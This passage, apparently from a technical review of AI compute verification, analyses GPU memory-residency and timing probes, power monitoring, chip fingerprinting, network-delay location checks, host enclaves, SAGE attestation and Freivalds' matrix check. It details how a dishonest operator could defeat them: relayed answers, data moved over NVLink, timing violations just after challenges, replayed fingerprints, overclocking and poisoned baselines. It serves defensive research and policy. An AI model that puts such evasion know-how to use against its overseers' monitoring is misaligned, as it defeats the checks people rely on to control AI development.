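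### What the residency test limits

In the main residency experiment, Monfared and colleagues filled 60 GB of an H100's memory and took 550 measurements. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was in HBM. The remote network added only about 25 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to distinguish.

They then ran language models next to the challenge data. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B fitted into the 36 GB that the challenge data left free on their 96 GB H100. Qwen2.5-72B needed 48 GB, so part of the challenge data spilled into the host's memory and the answers to the challenge came visibly later.

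So the test detects a job only if it needs more memory than the challenge data leaves free. On the more common 80 GB H100, a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB free. Any workload that fits in that 20 GB doesn't displace the block, and it can use every core on the GPU between challenges.

With 20 GB free, a single GPU can train a model of at most about 1.2 billion parameters, because Adam, the usual method for updating a model's parameters, takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter before any working data. But large training runs already spread their memory over many GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs each have 20 GB free, they have 200 TB in total, enough to hold the training state of a model with trillions of parameters. The small share per GPU would make training less efficient and require heavy traffic between GPUs, which a verifier might notice by other means but not with a residency test.

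Reserving 60 GB of GPU memory for challenge data also makes that memory unavailable for honest work. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-72B fits on one 80 GB GPU, but it would need at least three if 60 GB were reserved on each. Enlarging the block would restrict hidden work further but leave the honest operator with even less memory. Using the declared model's own weights as challenge data might ease this conflict, but the verifier would then need a copy of the weights to check the answers, and many developers would refuse to provide one.

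The time limit also affects how much space a hidden workload can gain. According to Monfared and colleagues' estimate, the extra delay is proportional to the amount of data crossing the bus. If moving all 60 GB adds 350 milliseconds, each gigabyte adds about 6 milliseconds. A verifier that set its limit halfway between the times for moving nothing and moving all 60 GB would let the prover move out 30 GB without being late, which would raise the hidden workload's space from 20 GB to 50 GB. The Qwen2.5-72B experiment suggests that a tighter limit is possible, since the delay showed when only about 12 GB spilled over. How tight the limit can be depends on how much the timing of honest answers varies, including any variation added by the permitted work.

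An untrusted host could move the challenge data to a neighbouring GPU instead of host memory. GPUs in the same server often have a direct link, NVLink, which on the H100 has about seven times the bandwidth of PCIe, so the move might add only around 50 milliseconds instead of 350. Monfared and colleagues mention NVLink as a possible route, but they tested absent data only with host memory. Even if every linked GPU holds its own distinct block, three GPUs with 20 GB free each could together store a fourth GPU's whole block, freeing all 80 GB of its memory.

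### Stopping the prover from recreating the data

A prover could also delete the challenge data and recreate it on demand. Truly random numbers would prevent this, but sending 60 GB of them to each of 10,000 GPUs would take 600 TB of data, and the verifier would have to keep a copy to check the answers. Sending a short seed for the GPU to expand is much easier, but the expansion has to be slow enough that nobody can redo it within the time limit.

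*Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, describes a scheme of this kind for proving that a machine is idle. The verifier sends 100 random bits, and the prover uses a deliberately slow function to expand them into enough data to fill 99% of its memory. The verifier then keeps sending new 100-bit numbers. For each one, the prover generates a second long string and computes its dot product with the stored data, which is a single bit. It must reply within twice the time an honest machine needs. A prover that kept much less of the data would have to run the slow function again and would reply far too late.

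The note warns that it probably contains major errors and describes the scheme as "very brittle". For example, the CPU could take over part of the dot product, and it is unclear whether the timing would expose this on an H100. Matrix multiplication might work better because GPUs have a larger advantage over CPUs at it. Nobody had tried the scheme on real hardware when the note appeared.

Filling 99% of an 80 GB GPU's memory leaves under 1 GB for any other work, hidden or honest. The note sketches a way for the prover to run a permitted computation inside the filled memory, as an obfuscated program on encrypted data, but present techniques would slow the computation enormously. The note also questions whether the approach is worth the trouble, since two rival states could instead put their GPUs in a data centre in Greenland and have technicians from both sides set them up together.

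*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey for the engineering firm Amodo Design, tests a more practical relative of these schemes. A memory wipe fills all of the memory at once, proves that the fill is complete, and then lets normal work resume. This stops a hidden job from carrying data across the wipe, unless it can send the data elsewhere first. The GPU fills its memory with hashes that depend on earlier hashes, arranged so that recreating any tested value takes at least a set number of steps. In one configuration, the server's CPU could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for an answer, too few to recreate a value, which took at least 65,536.

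From tests on a server with H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200 system, a newer and larger machine, would take 43 minutes. Daily wipes would take up about 3% of working time. Wiping the disks as well would raise the total to over 24 hours per wipe, because disks slow down badly during long writes. The wipe also has to cover the whole system at once, or the prover could keep its data by moving it to devices that haven't been wiped yet.

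### When to send a challenge

A prover that needs more space than the residency test allows could move the challenge data out, run its job, and put the data back before the next challenge. Its chance of success depends on the challenge schedule. In Monfared and colleagues' schedule, the verifier waits a random time before each challenge, drawn uniformly between 0 and 120 seconds. They considered exponentially distributed waits, which have no upper limit, but saw no practical advantage in them.

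Exponential waits are more likely than uniform waits with the same mean to catch a short violation. Suppose the prover moves the data out just after answering a challenge and restores it 30 seconds later. If waits are uniform between 0 and 120 seconds, the next challenge falls within those 30 seconds with probability 30/120, or 25%. If they are exponential with the same 60-second mean, the probability is 1 − e^(−30/60), or 39%.

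| Length of violation, starting just after a challenge | Uniform waits, 0–120 s | Exponential waits, mean 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8% | 15% |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 39% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 63% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 86% |

When waits between challenges are uniformly distributed up to a 120-second limit, the prover can use the time since the last challenge to lower its chance of detection. The chance of another challenge in the next second is lowest just after a challenge and rises as the limit approaches. A prover that starts a 30-second violation at a random moment has a 44% chance of detection, but starting right after a challenge cuts that to 25%. With exponentially distributed waits, the chance is 39% whenever the violation starts.

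For violations longer than about 96 seconds, the uniform schedule is better because its waits never exceed 120 seconds, while about one in seven exponential waits does. A verifier worried about 30-second violations could also keep the uniform distribution but shorten its range to 0–30 seconds, which would catch all of them but require four times as many challenges.

The difference between the schedules also shrinks if the prover repeats the violation. After ten separate 30-second violations, the probability that it has escaped every challenge is about 6% under the uniform schedule and 0.7% under the exponential one. A training run that lasts for months would need thousands of such swaps. A sensible prover would instead design its hidden job to fit in the memory that the test leaves free, in which case the schedule makes no difference.

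### What the probes cost

To measure overhead, Monfared and colleagues ran five language models, from TinyLlama to Qwen2.5-72B, in ten-minute runs with each probe and with none. The three compute probes ran continuously. They raised the GPU's power draw, took up memory, and noticeably reduced how many tokens (pieces of text) the models produced per second. The residency test ran at random moments within two-minute windows. It uses a lot of memory by design, but its effects on power and speed were negligible.

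The effect on speed can be negligible only if the model and the challenge data fit in memory together. A 48 GB model and a 60 GB block don't fit in 96 GB. In discussing the contention experiment, Monfared and colleagues write that keeping the block in place significantly slows such a model, and they count this as a deterrent to hidden work. An honest operator of a large model would face the same slowdown.

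Continuous probes may be practical for occasional audits or for machines that should be idle, but in a data centre in normal use they would take up much of the capacity the operator bought.

### What a late answer could mean

Suppose a GPU registered as an H100 takes 3.8 seconds on average to solve a matrix puzzle that an idle H100 solves in 2.3 seconds. The GPU may be running a hidden job, or it may be running Qwen2.5-7B, as declared. It could also be a slower chip than an H100, or it could have lowered its clock speed because it was hot. If the verifier has only its own clock, a slow network connection could cause the same delay.

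Network delays usually vary over time, so repeated measurements help rule them out as an explanation, although a prover that controls the host can add any delay. Using several probes together could show which part of the GPU is busy. For example, a job on the tensor cores should slow the matrix probe more than the delay function. But training and inference both rely on tensor cores, so this would not obviously distinguish them.

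Timing tests have the most trouble separating hidden work from permitted work. If the register allows a GPU to run Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier has to accept matrix times of about 4.7 seconds. The prover could then run Qwen2.5-7B on a GPU that should be idle and still pass, because the matrix test would take only 3.8 seconds. A tighter limit would have to follow the declared work hour by hour, including how many users the model was serving, and the prover supplies that information too.

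The verifier would need many honest measurements, covering different models, loads and chips, to set a sensible limit. Publicly funded computing centres could be one source. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that they publish labelled recordings of GPU readings from known AI jobs, and they could also record how long their GPUs take to answer probes.

A quick answer is also ambiguous. The GPU may have been idle, or it may have paused its other work. A hidden job may fit in the free memory, or another GPU of the same type may have answered.

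Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds for deciding when a machine has broken the rules, and they report no false-positive or false-negative rates. The α in their appendix can't substitute for these because it is the proof-of-work test's false-rejection rate under an ideal mathematical model, in which the verifier knows the honest solving rate and nothing else disturbs it. They leave a proper theory of detection and the question of how adversaries would adapt to future work.

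Response times can also reveal private information about the permitted work on the same GPU. Monfared and colleagues suggest padding or random delays as remedies, but either would make hidden work harder to detect.

### Measuring from outside the machine

Later work has mostly moved away from tests that run on the prover's own GPUs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) object that challenge-and-response schemes such as Monfared and colleagues' run their probes on untrusted hardware, and they study power meters outside the chips instead. Their objection is weaker against the timing, which the verifier measures with its own clock, than against everything the prover can do before it replies.

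Those meters also have serious limits. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with a power reading, as a fraction of what the machine could do in its declared number format. On A100 GPUs, the worst case was 1.16, which is more than the machine's whole declared capacity because the hidden work can use a faster format. A deliberately evasive schedule hid at least 0.41. With extra restrictions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell as low as 0.059.

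*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested only whether a GPU's electrical current matched its declared work. A model trained on recordings of idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the measurement windows that contained training, including training disguised with five evasion strategies. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, after a median of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The timing probes lack figures of this kind. If one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours were typical, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day.

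Kimpson's method also depends on a baseline recording made while only the declared work is running. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. Timing probes have the same weakness if the baseline comes from the prover's own machine.

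## Can a verifier tell which GPU answered, and where it is?

Timing tests work only if the GPU being tested is the one that answers, but an untrusted host can send the puzzle to another machine. If each GPU gets one 2.3-second matrix puzzle a minute, one spare GPU of the same model could answer for about 26 registered GPUs, leaving them free to train without interruption. Cheating on the residency test takes more hardware, because a spare 80 GB GPU has room for only one other GPU's 60 GB challenge block.

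The verifier therefore needs answers that only one chip, or at least only one type of chip, could have given. Researchers have tried two ways of getting them with software alone. One uses differences in how GPU models round numbers, and the other uses slight differences in how long signals take inside individual chips.

### Rounding identifies a type of GPU

A GPU stores each number with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, in a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 if the GPU does the subtraction first. If it first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504 and the final answer is 0.

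In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the order in which NVIDIA's tensor cores add products. The A100's generation adds eight products and then the next eight, while the H100's generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit of precision. The same matrix multiplication can therefore give slightly different results on the two generations.

These differences carry through to a language model's output. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the scores a known model gives to possible next words. It chose correctly among 18 combinations of GPU model, number format and software routine 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. On a setup closer to a commercial service, with 16 combinations, it reached 99.1%.

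The result depends on the software as well as the chip. The scores change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together, so the verifier needs reference data for each common batch size. It is also easy to mistake a software effect for a hardware one. Badash and colleagues open with a four-term sum that gives 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, but their reconstruction of the A100's arithmetic also gives 0 for that sum.

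Different GPU models can also round identically. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, has the same matrix arithmetic as the A100 (*Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, 2025).

Monfared and colleagues suggest adding a rounding fingerprint to their residency test. The GPU runs a fixed series of matrix operations, hashes the rounding errors into a key, and uses the key to scramble the challenge data. A GPU of the wrong model would get the wrong key. They accept that the prover could use another GPU of the same model, and they call the method "not a secure binding". Because the operations and their input are fixed, a prover could also compute the key once on an approved GPU and reuse it on any machine.

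Fresh inputs would prevent that, but a different processor can still imitate the rounding. Badash and colleagues' simulator runs on an ordinary CPU and matched the GPU bit for bit in 100,000 random small multiplications. But it took 47 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the way an H100 does, while an H100 at peak speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds. A rounding test is therefore evidence of the hardware only if it has a time limit.

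### Latency maps and individual chips

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used differences in speed between a GPU's execution units to recognise individual computers from a web page. More recent work measures data-centre GPUs in greater detail.

A GPU's streaming multiprocessors lie at different distances from each part of its memory system, so the same read takes longer from some than from others. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses these differences to check rented GPUs that offer the tenant no vendor attestation. Its program puts one block of threads on each multiprocessor and makes the blocks take turns, so that they don't slow each other down. Each block times a chain of reads in which each read must finish before the next begins. This produces a table of delays in clock cycles, with a row for each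 multiprocessor and a column for each memory region.

The program reduces the measurements to a summary of counts, averages and variances. It hashes the summary together with its own source code, the settings and some network measurements to make a *topology certificate*. A verifier can check the hashes and repeat the comparison without owning a GPU. The hashes show that nobody changed the summary afterwards, but not that a GPU produced the numbers.

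Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They kept the RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. The median jitter was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The maps also revealed the type of chip. The B200 consists of two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Its 148 multiprocessors fell into two groups of 74, and reads across the divide took 30 cycles longer. The H200 split into two groups of 66, and the older V100 didn't split.

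Alpay and Alpay tested whether the maps identify individual chips by comparing the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000. A classifier that saw only the shape of each multiprocessor's delays assigned every multiprocessor to the correct chip. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting. They acknowledge that the result does not establish that the method can separate two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that claim.

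*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compared two L40s. Their average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their latency maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the two GPUs apart every time. One likely reason is that NVIDIA switches off two of the 144 multiprocessors on each L40, and not always the same two. Two GPUs are too few to show how often a larger set would contain near-matches. The fine detail of the map also changes when the GPU is busy. A classifier trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual multiprocessors was right only 8.5% of the time under load, but 91.4% after retraining.

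The best evidence on telling apart GPUs of the same model comes from *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which tested a different method on 24 H200s. Threads across the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends on small physical differences. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. In these tests, the right GPU was always among the 24 on file. A real verifier would also have to reject GPUs it has no record of, and might have tens of thousands on file.

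A fixed latency map always gives the same fingerprint for a chip, so the prover can record it once and replay it forever. To counter this, Tee and Happel start their race from a number, or *seed*, chosen by the verifier, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. The verifier has to record the correct fingerprint for each seed before the chip is sold, and use each seed only once. Daily checks for five years would take about 1,800 seeds. At the experiment's eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, measuring them would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

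Nobody has yet shown that these fingerprints survive years of use, transport or changes in temperature. It is also unknown whether an attacker could learn to predict a chip's answers to new seeds.

### Location from network delay

A chip's location can matter as much as its model. US export controls, for example, bar advanced AI chips from certain countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that location checks would give owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips. Satellite positioning is a poor fit because GPS signals are easy to fake and often don't get through data centre walls (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

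The usual proposal is to measure network delay. A *landmark*, which is a server at a known place, sends a message and times the reply. If the machine is at distance *d*, the signal has to travel 2*d*, which takes at least 2*d* divided by the signal's speed. The machine can therefore be no farther away than

*r* = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 km a second. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds gives

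*r* = ½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km

With several landmarks, the machine must be in the area where all the circles overlap. The size of the circles depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light through fibre, so if the prover might have a microwave link, the safe figure is 118 km.

Delay can only enlarge the circle in which the machine could be, because a host can wait before it replies but can't answer an unpredictable message before it arrives. Busy or indirect network routes also add delay. A fast reply therefore shows that the machine that sent it is close, but a slow reply shows very little, since the machine could be next door or on another continent. So a rule has to require proof that chips are inside a permitted area. A verifier that only looks for signs of chips in forbidden places will miss any host that adds enough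 delay.

For the B200, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, or probes, around the world. They got replies on 169 probes and discarded one whose reply time was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest probe recorded the 0.79 milliseconds in the example above.

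Results are much worse without a landmark nearby. In an earlier test of a machine said to be in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which excluded Sydney and New York but not Reykjavik. Even the B200's precision might not be enough to tell which side of a border a chip is on, since a 79 km circle around Singapore would include parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. An enforcer would also want landmarks whose positions it had checked itself, because one of the public probes was apparently not where its owner had registered it.

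### Relayed answers

Network delay locates the machine that replies, which may not be the one with the GPU. In the B200 test, the probes timed replies from an open network port, so a prover could keep the GPU abroad and leave a cheap server in the permitted city to answer the probes.

Alpay and Alpay's certificate doesn't close this gap, because its latency map and network times are separate measurements, and hashing them together doesn't show that they came from the same place. The distant GPU could produce its map with no time limit, or the cheap server could send a stored copy. Alpay and Alpay argue that a stand-in GPU would be caught because its map would be different, which would work if the timed reply had to contain a fresh map.

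A relay fails only if the timed reply contains something new that only the right chip can produce, because the message then has to travel to that chip and back. Tee and Happel would time the fingerprint itself, but it takes 2.9 seconds to calculate, so a small change in speed can cause a large error in distance. Each millisecond corresponds to 100 km. A prover that made the calculation 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would gain 29 milliseconds and could move the chip 2,900 km. To limit the error to 100 km, the verifier would have to know the calculation time to within about 0.03%.

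Near-term proposals instead have the chip sign its reply with the vendor's attestation key. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this kind of location check as highly effective and not invasive, although it can't track chips in crates or warehouses. TechInformed reports that NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software will also estimate location from how long it takes to reach NVIDIA's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation, which has stronger attestation. NVIDIA describes the software as opt-in.

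### Fingerprints compared with a vendor's key

| Evidence | What it identifies | Whom the verifier must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding differences | A type of GPU and its software | Whoever collected the reference results | Another GPU of the same type gives the same answer |
| Latency map | A chip, in a test of two L40s | Whoever first mapped the chip, and the host that reports the new map | The host can resend an old map |
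| Seeded race | A chip, in a test of 24 H200s | Whoever recorded the answers before sale | Untested against attackers |
| Vendor's key | A chip that holds the key | The vendor, and the chip's protection of the key | A stolen key works on any machine |
| Network delay | The area around whatever replied | The landmarks | Relays |

A verifier that uses a fingerprint doesn't have to rely on the vendor's keys, which Tee and Happel think someone with physical possession of a chip might extract using ion beams or laser microscopes. But the verifier still has to trust whoever took the first measurement. If the prover takes it in its own data centre, it can register a decoy. If the measurement is taken before the chip is sold, the verifier has to trust the vendor or an inspector at the factory to do it honestly.

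Alpay and Alpay consider vendor attestation stronger where the hardware supports it, and they offer their certificate for "cooperative hosts". A host that controls the machine can cut the power, refuse to run the program or stay off the network. It must also report honestly, since it could run the program and report false numbers. The method is better suited to a tenant who wants to know whether a reseller has quietly swapped the GPU, or to an owner who wants to show that its chips are where they should be.

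If a chip stops answering, someone has to check on it in person. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours network checks backed by physical inspections. According to the paper, the network checks would produce leads for investigators, but their shortcomings have had too little attention.

Inspectors can be fooled as well. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China, in which the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. An inspector could guard against this by putting a sample of the GPUs into a trusted server and running the seeded race there. This would expose both replicas and working chips with false labels, without the risk of a relay, as long as a chip's fingerprint stays the same when the chip moves to another server.

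## What does an enclave on the host add if the GPU stays untrusted?

Without an enclave, a remote verifier has to time the GPU across the internet, through a host it doesn't trust. An enclave on that host lets the verifier run a small piece of its own code inside the prover's server. After remote attestation has confirmed which code the enclave loaded, the enclave can choose the challenges, time the answers and record the results. Monfared and colleagues call the enclave a "narrow trust root" because it can organise measurements but can't make the GPU behave correctly.

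### Closer measurements

The biggest gain is in timing. A message takes about 500 nanoseconds to cross PCIe, according to Ivanov and colleagues. In Monfared and colleagues' residency test, the network added about 25 milliseconds, or 50,000 times as much. If the prover moved the test's 60 GB of challenge data to a neighbouring GPU over NVLink, the answer might be delayed by only 50 milliseconds. A distant verifier could mistake that delay for network congestion, but an enclave in the same server can reach the GPU without going over the internet.

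The host can still pause the enclave. If the enclave reads the clock before it releases a challenge, a pause can only make the answer look later, which doesn't help a cheating prover. The enclave needs a clock that the host can't adjust, because a hypervisor can normally shift or rescale the cycle counter that software reads.

An enclave could also supply the residency test's challenge data with much less network traffic. A remote verifier has to send either all of the data or a short seed from which the prover could recreate it. An enclave can keep the seed secret, expand it into 60 GB of random-looking data, pass only the data to the GPU, and later regenerate just the parts it needs to check an answer. The host can copy the data as it crosses the bus, but it then has to store the copy somewhere slower than the GPU's own memory, so answers that rely on the copy should miss the time limit.

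The enclave can sign its log with a key that the operator can't read, so the operator can't rewrite an entry. But the operator can delete the log, or shut the enclave down and restart it from an older saved copy. If each entry is numbered and includes a hash of the previous one, the verifier can detect a gap, as long as it collects entries regularly and treats missing ones as failures.

### What the host still controls

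The GPU can't read an enclave's protected memory directly. On Intel TDX, the enclave copies its data into shared memory outside the protected area, and the data then crosses PCIe to the GPU (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*). The host can read or change anything in that shared memory.

The driver is also outside the enclave, so it can give the GPU other jobs before, after or between the enclave's jobs, and the enclave will have no record of them. It can also send the enclave's challenge to a different GPU, in the same server or another one. The host can delay the enclave or switch it off, which Ivanov and colleagues leave out of their threat model. A verifier could require a report every few minutes, but it would then need a policy for accidental crashes and maintenance.

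All of this assumes that the enclave itself is secure, although researchers have repeatedly broken both Intel's and AMD's designs.

An enclave can keep an accurate record of what the GPU sends back, but the verifier needs other evidence that the GPU is running the right program or returning the right results. Researchers have developed methods for checking each.

### Checking the program on the GPU

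SAGE, which Ivanov and colleagues built for the A100, is the most complete attempt to extend trust from an enclave to a GPU without a confidential mode. It adapts *software-based attestation*, an older technique for CPUs and small sensors in which a program calculates a checksum of its own code while a verifier times it. An attacker who changes the code should get the wrong checksum, and adding instructions should make the result late because the program already runs about as fast as the hardware allows.

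On the A100, it works like this:

1. A remote party attests an SGX enclave on the host. The enclave loads the check program into a buffer of 524,288 bytes in the GPU's memory and fills the rest of the buffer with random-looking data.
2. The enclave starts its timer and sends a fresh challenge for each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors.
3. The check program starts 221,184 threads, which occupy every thread slot and register on the chip. Each thread reads a piece of the buffer and mixes it into a running checksum. The checksum so far determines where the thread reads next, so an attacker can't predict which reads will land on altered code.
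4. A read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. While a thread waits, it performs a long series of shifts and additions on the checksum, so that an attacker has no idle cycles to use.
5. The GPU combines the threads' checksums and returns the total. The enclave calculates the same total on the CPU, and accepts the answer if the totals match and the GPU was on time.
6. The enclave and the check program agree on a secret key.
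7. From then on, the check program accepts only commands that carry proof of that key. It launches the user's job itself, so that an attacker can't substitute another job between the check and the launch.

Step 6 is difficult because the two sides share no secret at the start. They use Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side sends a public number derived from a private random one, and both can then calculate the same key. Without proof of who sent the numbers, the host could substitute its own. To prevent this, SAGE uses the checksum as a temporary password. When the GPU finishes calculating the checksum, nobody else should have had time to do so, and the GPU uses it to authenticate its reply. That reply commits the GPU to the values it reveals later. Ivanov and colleagues verified the protocol with a formal proof tool, assuming the checksum stays secret for long enough.

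The GPU also needs private random numbers, but it has no built-in source of them. SAGE gets them from races between threads that write to the same memory location. Generating a 256-bit number this way takes about 8 milliseconds.

### How small a change can SAGE detect?

Over 100 runs, the unmodified check took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds. They then simulated an attack by adding one do-nothing instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop. The mean rose to 0.4977 seconds. The fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, which is 0.2 milliseconds over the threshold, so the alarm would have caught the change in every run.

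This test is much finer than the timing probes, but the margin is small. About 0.5% of honest runs trigger the alarm, and SAGE then repeats the check. Hourly checks of 10,000 GPUs would lead to about 1,200 repeats a day, and about six GPUs a day would fail twice in a row if the errors were independent.

Ivanov and colleagues had to write the GPU's machine code themselves to get this precision. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's instruction set, so they worked out the format by decoding existing programs. Their version was about 230% faster than the one NVIDIA's tools produced. An attacker with a better understanding of the chip might find an even faster version, and could use the time saved to run other instructions.

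The version with the good detection margin is also vulnerable to an attacker who runs an altered copy of the check program while calculating the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the program can rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass, according to the current checksum. But the A100 has no command for clearing old instructions from its cache, so the program has to push them out by making its loop larger than the cache. The GPU then spends much of its time waiting for instructions.

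| Version of the check | Share of the A100's peak speed | Time on the GPU | Time for an Intel server CPU to calculate the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 99% | 0.49 s | 102 s |
| Self-rewriting code | 75% | 0.13 s | 47 s |
| Self-rewriting code with an added inner loop | 100% | 12.4 s | 2,337 s |

Self-rewriting code leaves a quarter of the GPU's speed unused, which an attacker could use to run added instructions. The inner loop removes this spare capacity, but the CPU then needs 39 minutes to work out the right answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. No practical version they tested resists both attacks. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

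Even the fixed version takes 102 seconds of CPU time per GPU, so an enclave that checked eight GPUs one after another would need almost 14 minutes. It could do this work in advance because it chooses the challenges.

After the check, SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of GPU programs that ran for more than about 14 milliseconds, not counting the time spent encrypting their data. However, Ivanov and colleagues tested it on a tiny neural network with two layers, and they leave to future research support for standard machine-learning software that splits its work between CPU and GPU.

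### Hostile code or a hostile GPU?

SAGE protects against hostile code on a GPU, but it trusts the chip itself to execute instructions as expected. The 2022 version also relies on the GPU's driver and software library. The version published in 2023 explicitly limits its defense to remote attackers who can change any software on the machine but not the hardware. It puts the GPU's firmware in the trusted computing base and assumes that the attacker can't use undocumented features of the GPU.

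That suits someone who owns a server and worries that hackers have taken it over, but in compute verification the owner is the suspect. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the enclave has exact information about the GPU's model and clock speed, which they consider reasonable when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. A prover that managed the GPU could run it above that clock speed. Running it 1% faster would save about 5 milliseconds, enough to offset the extra instruction in their simulated attack, which added less than 4.

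A prover could also pass the challenge to a faster GPU. Within one server, Ivanov and colleagues would check the most powerful GPU first and keep control of it while checking the others. For GPUs in other servers, they would tune the check so that the network delay alone makes a relayed answer late. But an average honest run finishes 2.3 milliseconds before the deadline, and a round trip between neighbouring servers in a data centre takes far less time than that, so a relayed answer could still arrive on time. The verifier might have to check all the GPUs at once, so that none is free to help another, and it would still miss any GPU that the prover hadn't registered.

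If the hardware works as specified, SAGE can provide some evidence that nothing else is running on the GPU alongside the user's job. The check leaves almost no room for other work while it runs, and the job starts immediately afterwards. After that, the evidence depends on how much of the GPU the job uses. In Ivanov and colleagues' 2022 version, the check program kept any thread slots the job didn't need. The 2023 version instead requires users to write jobs that fill the GPU, because an attacker could otherwise take over the unused part. Once a job ends, SAGE gives no further assurance until the next check.

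### Checking a matrix product

Another approach is to check the program's output instead of the program itself. This is useful only if checking is faster than redoing the work. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, can be checked much faster than it can be done, using a method the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Let *A* and *B* be square matrices with *n* rows and columns. The GPU returns a matrix *C* and claims that *C* = *AB*. The enclave picks a random vector *r*, in which each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies the result by *A*, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. It accepts *C* if

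*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

A correct *C* always passes, because *A*(*Br*) is the same as (*AB*)*r*. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *C* − *AB* has at least one non-zero entry, say *d*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. To pass, *Dr* must be zero in every row, so in row *i*

*d*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + (the other terms in the row) = 0

Suppose the enclave has already picked every entry of *r* except *r*ⱼ. The other terms then add up to a fixed number. Changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*ᵢⱼ, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two values can make the equation true. A wrong *C* therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. With *k* independent rounds, the probability is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is about 3% after five rounds and less than one in a million after 20.

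The standard way to multiply the matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. One round of the test takes 3*n*², fewer by a factor of *n*/3, because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, one round takes about 11,000 times fewer multiplications than the full product, and five rounds take about 2,200 times fewer.

The GPU must return *C* before it has access to *r*. If it had *r* in advance, it could construct a wrong answer that passes the check. An enclave can keep *r* secret on the prover's own machine.

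An enclave also removes the need to send the matrices, each 2.1 GB at 16 bits per number, to a distant verifier. But even inside the server, moving the data can take longer than the multiplication being checked. An H100 at peak speed could multiply two matrices of this size in about 70 milliseconds, while moving all three matrices across PCIe at 64 GB a second would take about 100. The test therefore works best when the enclave already has *A* and *B*, or when it checks only some of the products.

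### Rounding errors

The test requires exact equality, but rounding depends on the order of the additions, so even an honest GPU's *Cr* will usually differ slightly from the enclave's *A*(*Br*). The enclave could accept small differences, but a dishonest GPU could then hide small errors.

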